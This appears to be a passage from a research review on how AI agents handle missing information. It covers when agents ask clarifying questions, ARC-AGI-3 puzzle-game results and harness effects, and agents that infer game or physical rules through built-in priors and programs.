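Newer models are much better at this. In the December 2026 ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7, about twice Claude Opus 4.6's 38.3. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3. These appear to be the percentages of all tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Opus 4.6 scores higher here than in the original study, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The test gives agents some help by telling them that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask when they can't find something. Two hundred of the 300 tasks are public, so developers could have trained models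 on them.

Agents often need to start work before they can ask a good question. When Trinh and colleagues stopped Claude Opus 4.6 from looking at the databases, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. The model noticed many of the gaps only when it compared the request with the data.

If an agent waits too long to ask for missing information, the answer can be useless. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents missing information at different points in a task. On one set of tasks that involved using software tools, agents that never learned the missing part of the goal succeeded within three attempts 40% of the time. The rate rose to 78% when agents learned it after 10% of the expected work, but only to 44% when they learned it halfway through. Supplying missing details about which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway.

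The pattern was different for missing constraints. On programming tasks, agents succeeded 81% of the time when they learned the constraint early, 68% when they learned it near the end, and 56% when they never learned it. According to the study's summary, any kind of clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but these figures contradict that. Learning a constraint late can still help if the agent has time to repair its work.

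In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Every session had incomplete instructions, so asking in half of them was not necessarily excessive, although the researchers describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much. GPT-5.2's timing was a clearer problem, because its first question came on average 43% of the way through the task, too late for most questions about the goal.

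*LHAW* (2026) provides better evidence of unnecessary questions because it examined their content. GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything. Gemini models more often asked too little, in 31% of such trials. Extra questions take up the user's time, and *Asking What Matters* (2026) notes that the answers can also fill the model's context with irrelevant information.

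Simply telling a model to ask may replace one problem with the other. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given such prompts either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They propose training with separate rewards for deciding when to ask and for choosing a useful question. The second reward measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer:

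```
reward = log p(correct answer, given the reply) − log p(correct answer, without the reply)
```

If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80%, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. A vague question that leaves the probability at 20% gets no reward. Trinh and colleagues also trained a model to ask questions, using a reward based on Ask-F1. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement transferred between programming and database tasks.

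## Can agents discover the rules by trying things?

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of AI. Players have to work out the rules and the goal of each game by acting in it. An agent has nobody to ask and no files to search. At the launch on 25 March 2026, people scored 100% and leading AI models 0.26%, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, the best models scored between 97% and 100%, at least with software that preserved their earlier work.

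### How the games work

The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo its last action or click on a cell. Nothing changes until it acts. A model is told only that it is playing a game, that it should try to win, and how to submit an action.

In the game LS20, for example, the player must reach a goal that stays locked until the "key", a figure in the corner of the screen, matches the goal's figure in shape, colour and orientation. Stepping on certain floor tiles changes the key. The player has to discover that the key matters, that the tiles change it and that the goal can be locked.

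The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They kept basic assumptions about objects, geometry, physics and agents, much like those some psychologists attribute to infants. So a player can't rely on knowing what ladders or spikes are for, but it can guess that a solid-looking block will stop it.

The human score of 100% means that some untrained people can solve each game at first sight, not that a typical person solves them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games in which at least two of them finished every level.

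An agent's score for a level depends on how many actions it needs compared with people:

```
level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15
```

Here `h` is the median number of actions among people who finished the level on their first attempt, and `a` is the agent's number. An agent that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, an agent that matched people on the first level and then got stuck would score 1/15, or 6.7%. An agent that averages 0.26% can therefore have finished little more than a few opening levels, using many more actions than people needed.

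Every action counts towards the total, including those a player uses to find out what a key does, so an agent that guesses a rule correctly will outscore one that tests it first. A good score can come from good priors or fast learning, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

### From 0.26% to 99.9%

ARC Prize ranks models on 55 semi-private games, which it does not publish. At launch, scores ranged from 0.10% for Grok 4.20 to 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows some later results. The two columns differ in the harness, the software around the model that controls its observations, memory and tools.

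| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the ARC Prize team attributed Opus 5's jump in July to stronger logical reasoning, which helped it explore and plan without guidance. GPT-6 Astra's scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the provider's harness and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. However, the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game,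 while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried.

For the models released since then, ARC Prize's *Results* lists one score each without separating the harnesses: 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2's score is presumably from the provider's harness, because its standard-harness score is much lower. The standard-harness scores for the last three models in the table come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's December results. Smaller models still do badly. Claude Haiku 5.5, from October, scored 2.8%.

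### What does the harness add?

The standard harness works the same way for every company's model. With it, the model can carry forward the notes it writes but loses its private reasoning after each action. The provider's harness carries that reasoning over from one request to the next, and it summarises the older parts of a conversation that gets too long instead of cutting them off. Neither harness gives the model any information about a game's rules.

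The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% therefore suggests that Astra can infer nearly all the rules it needs but often fails to retain them. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, by Liu and colleagues, gives more direct evidence. Astra later drifted from a correct understanding of a game mechanism in 55 of 221 cases with the standard harness and in 4 of 132 with the provider's harness. When it drifted, Astra had already inferred the rule but failed to keep using it. The comparison between harnesses is rough because the runs with the provider's harness left fewer written traces of what the model understood.

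Memory helped Astra more than extra reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the provider's harness with reasoning set to "none", 34 points above its best score in the standard harness. TNW also notes that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

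TNW's title overstates this, however. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described running GPT-5.6 Sol with the same two features, retained reasoning and summarised history. Sol's score on the public games tripled from about 13%, which puts it near 40%. Astra got 99.9% on harder games with similar help, so the model clearly mattered too. ARC Prize replied that its standard set-up leaves out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

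Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, measured what each part of a harness contributes. They built a harness that shows the model pictures of the game, stores every picture and lets the model look back at any of them. They added its parts to GPT-5.6 Sol one at a time and tested each version on the 25 public games:

| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, with each board written out as numbers | 13.3% |
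| Pictures instead of numbers | 47.3% |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.7% |
| One continuous conversation, summarised when too long | 65.8% |
| Two files for the model's notes | 70.1% |
| Stored pictures that the model can look up and enlarge | 94.1% |
| Exact colours of chosen pixels | 99.0% |

The two largest gains came from changing how the game was shown to the model and from letting the model look at it again. But when Han and colleagues put the number grids back into the finished system, it did about as well as with pictures, so the model could evidently read the numbers. The grids probably hurt performance in the official harness partly because of their length. Each board took about 4,000 tokens as numbers and 308 as a picture, so the grids left less room for the history of the game.

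With the full harness, Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games, up from 40.7%. Han and colleagues acknowledge that these games came out before the models and may have been in their training data. ARC Prize refuses to rank scores on public games. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

A harness can also include what its designers know about the games. In early tests, researchers at Duke University developed a harness using three of the public games. On a variant of another game, TR87, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on BP35 the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize used this result to argue for testing models without special harnesses. This objection applies less to the provider's harness, because its memory features support long conversations of any kind.

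### How weaker models go wrong

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of two models from the spring of 2026, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and people checked the findings.

Most often, the models identified what an action did but never turned it into a useful rule. In a painting game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another key poured paint. It never inferred from these effects that it should rotate the container before pouring.

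Winning a level could reinforce a mistake about the rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a game called KA59 in 37 actions while working from the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this to work. The next level required pushing shapes into place, but the model kept using the same assumption and never recovered.

Both models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated LS20 as Breakout, a game about hitting bricks with a ball, and wasted actions on rules that did not apply. This is over-applying a whole set of rules instead of one. Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right one and then moved on to another.

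In *Guessing Without Momentum*, Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) studied a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a smaller open model. On the third level of LS20, the model named a new tile that changes the key's colour in all four recorded plays, and in one it called the tile a "color wheel". In three of the four, it then walked to the goal with a key of the wrong colour and lost a life. All seven people in the comparison used the colour tile before they turned the key.

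The researchers also examined 50 plays in which the model had got stuck on a level. It had stated a candidate rule in every one. They counted a test of the rule as proper if its result could have proved the rule wrong. By that standard, the model properly tested the rule before relying on it in 11 plays, partly tested it in 25 and did not test it in 14. But the count is unreliable. When the researchers had 32 of the plays read again without the earlier labels, the number judged to include a test rose from 8 to 21.

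People seemed more willing than the model to go back and check. In 9 of 18 human plays of LS20, the player turned the key a second time before entering the goal, which showed again what the tile did. The model did this in one of four plays. Aioanei and colleagues call this habit of returning to an open question "momentum". They acknowledge that a player might step back onto a tile for other reasons.

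If skipped tests are the problem, training the model to test its rules should help. The researchers fine-tuned it on 736 replies rewritten to include checks, then ran the original and fine-tuned versions on 30 games not used in training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that stated a rule as code | 68 | 678 |
| Share of those that checked the rule against past moves | 18% | 82% |
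| Median length of a reply, in tokens | 378 | 1,370 |
| Levels completed | 141 | 55 |

The model checked far more and completed far fewer levels. Each game had a 48-minute limit, and the longer replies probably used up much of it. Every training example contained a check, so the model could not learn when checking is worth the time. An agent must similarly judge whether bumping into an unfamiliar wall to test it is worth the time.

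Facts helped the model more than advice did. At one point in a game called FT09, the model had misread a pattern, and its next step matched the one in a successful play in only 7 of 48 attempts. With a reminder to check its work, it matched in 1 of 16 attempts, and with a note giving the fact it had missed, it matched in 11 of 16. Over whole games, though, a package of such notes and other help made no detectable difference.

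A single failure is also weak evidence of what a model can do. The researchers restored the game and the conversation at four points in failed plays and let the model continue without help. It completed the level in 19 of 40 attempts, so a useless fix tried once at such a point would have had an almost even chance of appearing to work.

The same open model did much better in another system. In the ARC Prize competition, where entries run without internet access on limited hardware, the best entry from Aioanei's team scored 34.38. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56 for an entry whose agents tested their ideas in short sequences of actions and kept files of confirmed and rejected rules. That fits the view that careful testing helps when it is brief and the agents keep the results. However, Frieder made many other changes, including further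 training, and doesn't credit any single one for the score.

### What people and models say while they play

Scores and move records don't show when a player understands a rule, so Liu and colleagues asked people to talk as they played, in a study published in October 2026. They collected 144 completed playthroughs of the 25 public games from 64 people and compared them with 250 published runs by AI models on the same games.

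The researchers listed 354 mechanisms in the games, such as "clicking a green support removes it". They added code to each game to record when a player first triggered each mechanism. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then read the transcripts and moves to find when the player first showed that they understood it correctly. The researchers checked 100 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 97.

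Sometimes the understanding came before the trigger. One person identified a green spot as the goal before action 14 and reached it after action 23. This was rare for everyone:

| Player | Mechanisms recognised before first triggering them |
|---|---|
| People | 4.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra with its provider's harness | 5.6% |
| Claude with OPINE-World | 7.3% |
| GPT and Claude with Schema | 9.2% and 10.8% |
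| GPT and Claude with VISTA | 9.6% and 11.3% |
| Models without these harnesses | 9.3% to 13.2% |

Schema and OPINE-World are harnesses in which the model writes the game's rules as a program. Harnesses don't seem to give the models their foresight, because models without a harness anticipated at least as much.

These figures do not show that models have better priors than people. A model usually writes out its expectations before it acts, whereas people talk while they play and leave a lot unsaid. The figures also cover only mechanisms that a player both triggered and demonstrably understood, which probably leaves out the most obvious assumptions. For example, one mechanism in BP35 is the wall rule, which is that pressing left against a solid block does not move the player. Someone who takes this for granted has no reason to mention it, and ordinary movement did not count as evidence of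 understanding. Someone who never presses against a block never triggers the mechanism, so it is left out of the calculation.

People and models were alike in several other ways. People compared a game with something familiar in 26% of their plays, and models did so in 22% of their successful runs with the three harnesses. One person thought an object was a teleport pipe from the Mario games, then dropped the idea when it didn't work. In both groups, about half of the actions meant to gather information tested a specific idea. Both groups corrected about three quarters of their recorded false beliefs about mechanisms (11 of 15 for people and 451 of 593 for models), though the human figure comes from very few cases.

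People and the models differed more in how they explored. When people acted to gather information, 41% of the time they were trying something unfamiliar to see what it did, compared with 11% for the models. People also settled for rougher descriptions, which appeared in 50% of human plays and 14% of the models' runs. One player described an enemy as following the player's path and planned a detour based on that, without working out the delay in its movement. By contrast, a model recorded the exact rows of one patrolling enemy's route and its cycle of eight moves.

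People had to finish a practice game within ten minutes to enter the study, and the analysis left out games they failed to complete. The VISTA runs were also chosen for success, and the comparisons of analogies, exploration and errors used only successful model runs. The study therefore can't show whether people or models that failed explored differently. The instructions also asked people to favour detailed talk over speed, while the models ran with different amounts of computing and left different kinds of records. Because the games are public, they may also have been in the models' training data.

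### Familiar assumptions or new learning?

Most of what the models understood in these games came after they had seen a mechanism at work. This was true of at least 87% of the recognitions with a recorded trigger in every set of runs. This is good evidence of learning, as are the scores of 97% and above on semi-private games, whose mechanics ARC Prize deliberately made different from those of the public games.

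But a model can learn a new game quickly because its training has given it good prior assumptions about the rules. Developers could train a model on huge numbers of similar games, giving it assumptions that work very well for this format but perhaps for nothing else. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that something similar happened with its two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used those benchmarks' colour code, in which 3 means green, although its instructions didn't mention the code.

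Testing agents in a world where familiar expectations fail would help separate the two explanations. Liu and colleagues recommend environments like Mars, which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. Mars changes the terrain, the behaviour of characters and the steps that tasks depend on in ways that contradict common sense. An agent that relies on priors should do much worse there than in an ordinary version of the same world, while the drop should be smaller for an agent that learns from what happens.

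Some rule changes are easier to discover than others. If open floor on an agent's usual route now blocks movement, the agent is stopped the first time it tries to cross and can start to learn the new rule. An agent that keeps taking the detour around a wall won't find out that the wall has become passable, so a test full of passable walls would mostly measure whether agents explore when nothing has gone wrong.

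The rules in ARC-AGI-3 are also easier to learn because they involve no chance and most effects are immediately visible. AutumnBench, which Warrier and colleagues published in 2026, includes hidden states and random outcomes, so a single trial may reveal very little. If a door opens on 30% of attempts, an agent will see three failures in a row about 34% of the time (0.7³). The chance of seeing only failures doesn't fall below 5% until the ninth attempt. An agent used to ARC-AGI-3 might record the door as a wall after one failure.

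## Do built-in assumptions about objects and causes help?

People learn about many walls by bumping into one because they assume that things that look alike behave alike. A designer can build such an assumption, called a structured prior, into an agent by excluding some rules or by treating some as more likely than others.

### Six identical walls

Bayes' rule describes how a learner should combine a prior with evidence:

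```
P(rule | observations)  ∝  P(observations | rule) × P(rule)
```

`P(rule)` is the prior, the probability the learner gives a rule before seeing any observations. `P(observations | rule)` is the likelihood, the probability of the observations if the rule is true. The learner multiplies the two for every candidate rule, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Each rescaled product is the rule's posterior, its probability given the observations.

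Suppose a maze has six identical grey cells, and each one either always blocks the agent or always lets it through. If the agent assumes that objects of the same kind follow the same rule, then either all the grey cells block or none do. A bump into one grey cell is certain in the first case and impossible in the second, so a single bump shows that all six block.

If each of the six grey cells has its own rule, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of open and blocked cells. With equal priors, bumping into one blocked cell eliminates 32 of them and leaves a 50% chance that any other grey cell is blocked. The agent therefore has to try all six cells to learn which ones are blocked.

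An agent can also give some weight to both possibilities. The table shows the chance it should give to the next untried grey cell being blocked:

| Prior | After one bump | After one bump and one cell that lets the agent through |
|---|---|---|
| Rules attach to kinds | 100% | no candidate fits |
| 80% kinds, 20% individual cells | 90% | 50% |
| Rules attach to individual cells | 50% | 50% |

The 90% is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5. The weights are still 80 and 20 after the first bump because the bump was equally likely under both kinds of rule. If the agent then passes through the next cell, no rule about grey cells in general can be right, and all the weight moves to the rules about individual cells.

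An agent that has excluded a rule cannot learn it later, because a prior of zero stays zero whatever the evidence. Excluding rules makes learning fastest when those rules are false. Giving them a low prior instead leaves the agent slightly less confident after it first bumps into a wall, but lets it recover if they turn out to be true.

### EMPA

In 2021, Tsividis and colleagues built EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent), a learning program that takes the restrictive approach. They call the method theory-based reinforcement learning because EMPA starts with a general theory of how objects and agents behave and learns the details of each game from experience.

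EMPA receives a list of the objects on the screen, with their classes and positions, so it doesn't have to learn to identify them from the image. Its candidate rules specify how each class of object moves, what happens when objects from two classes touch, and when the game ends. An object might stand still, fly in a straight line or chase another object. EMPA chooses the outcome of each type of contact from 14 options, one of which returns the moving object to where it was, as a solid wall would. A game ends when the number of objects in some class reaches zero, for instance when no diamonds are left.

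With ten classes of object, these options allow more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games. EMPA starts by treating them all as equally likely, so its advantage comes entirely from the rules it excludes. Because outcomes depend on an object's class, one collision is usually enough to learn what happens when two classes meet, and ten classes form only 45 pairs. The exceptions are outcomes that also depend on what the player is carrying, such as a door that opens only for a player with a key.

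EMPA uses this structure to choose what to try. It lists the pairs of classes that have not yet touched in its observations, then plans a route that will bring a pair together. When its character picks something up, EMPA puts the character's contacts with other objects back on the list, since the outcomes may have changed. To plan, it simulates the game under the most probable rules and searches for a sequence of actions that wins or produces a collision on the list. If its character doesn't end up where the simulation predicted, it plans again.

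The researchers told EMPA which objects were walls and that walls don't move. They did not tell it that walls block movement, but it learned this after one collision.

They tested EMPA on 90 simple games, each with four to six levels, and recruited 300 people for comparison. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, and the colours varied from person to person, so nobody could recognise a wall or a key by its picture. The measure of efficiency was:

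```
efficiency = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)
```

EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games, and more efficient than people on roughly two thirds. The Double Deep Q-Network, the algorithm from the earlier Atari comparison, was over 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and over 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a version of Zelda where the player must fetch a key while avoiding monsters, people and EMPA finished within 500 steps. The network needed 100,000 steps for the first four levels and never finished the fifth. Rainbow, a newer algorithm of the same type, did no better on average.

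These results show how much the right assumptions can help, but the test conditions strongly favoured EMPA. The network had to learn from raw images, while EMPA did not. More importantly, EMPA's candidate rules are written in the same language as the games, so the true rules were nearly always among them. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work as well in environments that match its assumptions less closely.

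The assumptions about rules were not enough by themselves. EMPA failed on many of the games when the researchers replaced its planned collisions with random exploration, because an agent moving at random rarely picks up a key and carries it to a door.

### Letting a language model write the rules

More recent systems have a language model write candidate rules as a computer program. A general programming language can express almost any rule, including one about a single cell, so the designer excludes far fewer rules. The prior comes from the language model's training, which determines the rules it generates first.

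*WALL-E* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses learned rules to correct a language model's predictions of whether an agent's next action will succeed. The system compares these predictions with what happens, and the model proposes rules to explain the differences and translates them into code. After a failed attempt in the game Minecraft, the system learned that mining doesn't work if the tool is wrong for the material, and the agent switched from a stone pickaxe to an iron one.

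The system then discards every rule that makes a wrong prediction or covers only cases the model already predicted correctly. It would therefore probably discard a rule that walls block movement, for much the same reason that human authors leave it out.

| Minecraft set-up | Average success |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 37% |
| Agent checks its plans against the model's predictions | 38% |
| Agent has the learned rules but no predictions to check | 61% |
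| Agent checks its plans against predictions corrected by the rules | 69% |

The model's uncorrected predictions were almost useless for planning, which suggests that its prior was wrong or incomplete where planning depended on it. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, WALL-E reached a 95% success rate, matching the best earlier method. These results are from 2024, and current models would probably need fewer corrections.

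Schema, the system that Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe, gives the language model much more control. The model writes a program that takes the current situation and an action and predicts what the agent will see next. It then works with four operations, in whatever order it likes:

- **Hypothesise.** The model writes or edits the program, including how it divides the screen into objects.
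- **Certify.** The harness replays every recorded action through the program and lists each wrong prediction.
- **Plan.** The model searches for a route inside the program, which uses up no moves in the real game.
- **Act with verification.** The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and cancels the rest as soon as a prediction fails.

In one level of LS20, the ARC-AGI-3 game with the changing key, the program predicted that the key would stay orange, but it turned blue. In a replay afterwards, the program correctly predicted the results of 138 of the 139 recorded actions. The model added a rule that the tile changes the key's colour, and the revised program got all 139 right.

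Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding tools, which already let a model keep notes and run code. With Schema, scores on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 58.7% to 99.2% for Claude Fable 5, from 62.3% to 96.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 45.4% to 86.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. The models' training data ended before the games came out, so they are unlikely to have memorised the rules.

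To see which operations mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
| Without certification | 62.3% |
| Without planning inside the program | 59.2% |
| Rules kept as ordinary prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without verification during a plan | 52.4% |

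The differences are less certain than they look. In the main experiment, the full system with the same model averaged 84.8% on these ten games, 12 points more than in the ablation. The ablation's limit of 2,000 actions per game does not seem to explain the gap, because the main run cleared all its levels in fewer. Two runs of the full system can apparently differ by more than the 10.6 points lost by removing certification. The 20-point drop without verification is more convincing.

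The recorded games also show how these operations help. In another level of LS20, the agent had to refuel at stations that work only once. Without verification, it assumed it could reuse them and committed to a 43-action plan that returned to a spent station. The station vanished when the agent left it on the first action, which contradicted the assumption, but the agent carried out the other 42 actions and ran out of energy. Certification guards against rule changes that fit the current level but fail on earlier ones. In the game AR25, a version of the agent without certification made such a change, and the new rule mispredicted 15 of 16 actions from the first level that the old rule had predicted correctly.

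### Keeping track of what is uncertain

A program that fits every observation can still be wrong about anything the agent hasn't tried. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, address this by also counting what has happened for each combination of object type, action and circumstances. The agent gets a priority for each combination:

```
priority = 1 − (count of the most common outcome) / (1 + number of trials)
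```

A kind of wall that nobody has touched has a priority of 1. The priority falls to 0.5 after one bump and to 0.14 after six. If five trials end in a bump and one goes through, it is 0.29. In these games, the same action on the same kind of object should always have the same effect, so the system also takes mixed results as a sign that its categories may be too coarse. It then looks for a difference that would explain the odd result, such as a mark on the cell.

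OPINE-World scored 84.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with GPT-5.5 and 78.4% with Claude Opus 4.8. Without the counts, the Opus 4.8 version scored 58.2% and finished 12 games instead of 20. In the nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, the full system discovered 920 distinct effects and the reduced one discovered 449. Both could model nearly every effect they encountered, so Courtis and colleagues conclude that the counts mainly improve exploration. That seems right, although the full system also reached more levels and so had more new effects to find.

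A further experiment shows that too much built-in structure can make predictions less accurate. The researchers gave several versions of the system the same observations from one game. One version had to attach every rule to a type of object, and it was the worst at predicting new situations. Many effects in the game involved several objects at once, and when the model chose the wrong types early, it had to rewrite much of the program. The most accurate version tracked objects by type but could write rules involving several objects at once.

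### Common sense for robots

A robot's designers can't let it discover every rule by bumping into things. Two recent methods give a conventional planning program common-sense rules before the robot moves.

*UniDomain* (Ye, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) extracted rules from 12,393 videos of robots handling objects. A vision-language model compared frames from before and after each action and wrote the action's preconditions and effects in PDDL. Language models then wrote test problems for each small domain file and checked whether the resulting plans made physical sense. The combined collection has 3,137 actions. For a given type of task, the system selects relevant files and merges them into one, so that a planner can combine rules from separate videos.

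The researchers tested UniDomain with a merged domain file of 61 actions on 100 tasks, such as sorting blocks and putting away kitchen items. It succeeded on 85%, compared with 51% for Code-as-Policies, in which a language model writes the plan as code. When UniDomain used the single closest domain file instead of a merged one, it succeeded on only 19%.

One task was to put a jujube, a small fruit, in a green bowl that was leaning in a drying rack. Code-as-Policies put the fruit straight into the leaning bowl. UniDomain first took the bowl out of the rack and set it on the table, although the instruction didn't mention this. Of UniDomain's 15 failures, about eight came from misreading the picture, five from actions or conditions missing from the merged file, and two from misunderstanding the goal. People operated the robot by remote control, so the success rates measure the plans, not the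 robot's ability to carry them out.

Learning from successful demonstrations can also produce rules that are too strict, because a video shows what was true when an action worked but doesn't show which of those conditions the action needed. When UniDomain merges two versions of an action, it keeps the preconditions of both. If one video led the model to require a clear table for picking up a cup, the merged action could require a clear table for picking up any cup. The tests didn't include matching tasks that would reveal such overly strict rules.

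*Commonsense-Grounded Path Planning from Abstract Instructions* (Endo, Honda and Yonetani, 2026) covers rules that a robot can physically break. Its system, CoRS, plans routes through a simulated supermarket, restaurant and hospital from vague instructions such as "move carefully". A vision-language model describes each area that might matter, such as a wet floor or a queue. A language model is then used to judge whether each area is worth a detour to avoid, and which of two areas is more important to avoid. These judgments produce a ranking, and a standard search program finds the route that best follows it.

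The ranking of what to avoid changes with the task. A robot carrying a full tray gives higher priority to avoiding a wet floor than to avoiding a resting person, while a noisy robot gives higher priority to avoiding the person. If every route crosses something undesirable, the robot crosses whatever ranks as least important to avoid.

Endo and colleagues tested CoRS on 1,350 problems, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 for its judgments. The ranges cover the three environments:

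| Method | Route matched the researchers' answer | Crossed an area it never should | Took a needless detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the route | 34.0–40.4% | 52.0–64.5% | 5.3–24.7% |
| Model picks one of three routes | 57.8–61.8% | 31.5–43.0% | 0–10.0% |
| Model scores each area separately | 64.4–70.7% | 0.5–24.0% | 38.0–72.0% |
| CoRS | 76.0–81.3% | 0–6.5% | 30.0–48.7% |

CoRS was much better at avoiding dangerous areas, such as the floor around a worker on a ladder. Its main weakness was over-applying constraints, partly because once the model classifies an area as worth a detour, the search allows a detour of any length.

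Most of its errors, though, came from the vision-language model's descriptions of the areas. When the researchers supplied their own descriptions, the overall match with their answers rose from 79.0% to 95.3%, and needless detours fell from 38.2% to 5.6%. In one scene, the vision-language model mentioned a cleaning sign but not the dry tiles under it. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, assumed that the floor had a film of water too thin to see and took a route twice as long. Opus 5 agreed with the researchers' rankings more often than Haiku did, but it also took more needless detours, so its routes matched their answers slightly less often. The researchers wrote those answers themselves, and other people might judge some detours differently.

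### What if one wall is different?

A strong prior does the most harm when the world breaks it without any visible sign. If one of the six grey cells were a shortcut, EMPA would probably never find it, because it has no reason to touch another grey cell after its first bump. If EMPA did pass through by accident, it could not represent the rule that this one cell is different. It explains exceptions by the state of its own character, so it would look for the cause in something the character was carrying.

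Schema and OPINE-World can write a rule about one cell, and either would detect that a move into a grey cell had succeeded against its predictions, but only if it tried the move. OPINE-World's counts give it some reason to try, since a single bump leaves a priority of 0.5, though many untested objects would rank higher. None of these studies used a world with deliberately altered rules, such as Mars, so we know little about how well the systems recover from false assumptions.

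Another objection is that the best general models may no longer need special structure. GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in a harness that doesn't require it to write the rules as a program. Zeng and colleagues' results on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, point the same way. The games consist of letters, numbers and symbols, so assumptions about solid objects are of little use. The table shows how many of the 21 public games Astra won, averaged over three runs:

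| Reasoning effort | Basic harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 8.7 | 19.3 |
| High | 15.0 | 19.7 |
| Maximum | 18.0 | 20.3 |

Schema's advantage shrank from about eleven games to two as the model reasoned more. With enough time, a strong model seems able to do much of what Schema adds, such as checking a new rule against old evidence. Schema was still cheaper, at $3.40 per completed level compared with $4.00.

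The case for writing rules as programs is stronger for long tasks. MazeBench is a world of 256 connected rooms with 100 hidden gems. After 20,673 actions, Astra had collected 30 gems with Schema and 23 with OpenAI's coding tool, at a similar cost, though this compares single runs. Early in its run with Schema, Astra learned that a player on ice slides until it hits a wall or reaches ordinary ground. Astra reached another icy room about 25,000 actions later, after the harness had condensed its conversation history at least 35 times. The program still contained the sliding rule, so Astra only had to add the new room's layout. It found a 38-action route to the gem, and every move went as the program predicted.

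## Does training on many domains teach a model to infer rules?

Developers can try to teach a model assumptions about rules by training it on many environments, instead of building those assumptions into the system. A test of whether the model has learned to infer rules must use a rule that is new to it and missing from its instructions. Most published tests change the rule but state the new one in the prompt, so they measure how well a model uses stated rules.

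### How VLMFP writes rules from a picture

VLMFP, Hao and colleagues' two-model system, produces both PDDL files from a picture of a board and a short description of the game, without playing the game or consulting a person.

One of its models acts as a simulator. The researchers took a small vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and fine-tuned it on 430,000 simulated action sequences from six grid worlds. From a board and a list of moves, it learned to describe the board, predict what each move would do and explain why. The other model, GPT-4o, knows PDDL well but reads boards poorly. The system works in four steps:

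1. The simulator describes the board in words, and GPT-4o writes a domain file and a problem file.
2. The system checks that the files are valid and fit together. If the problem file lists ice holes but the domain file never defines them, GPT-4o has to try again.
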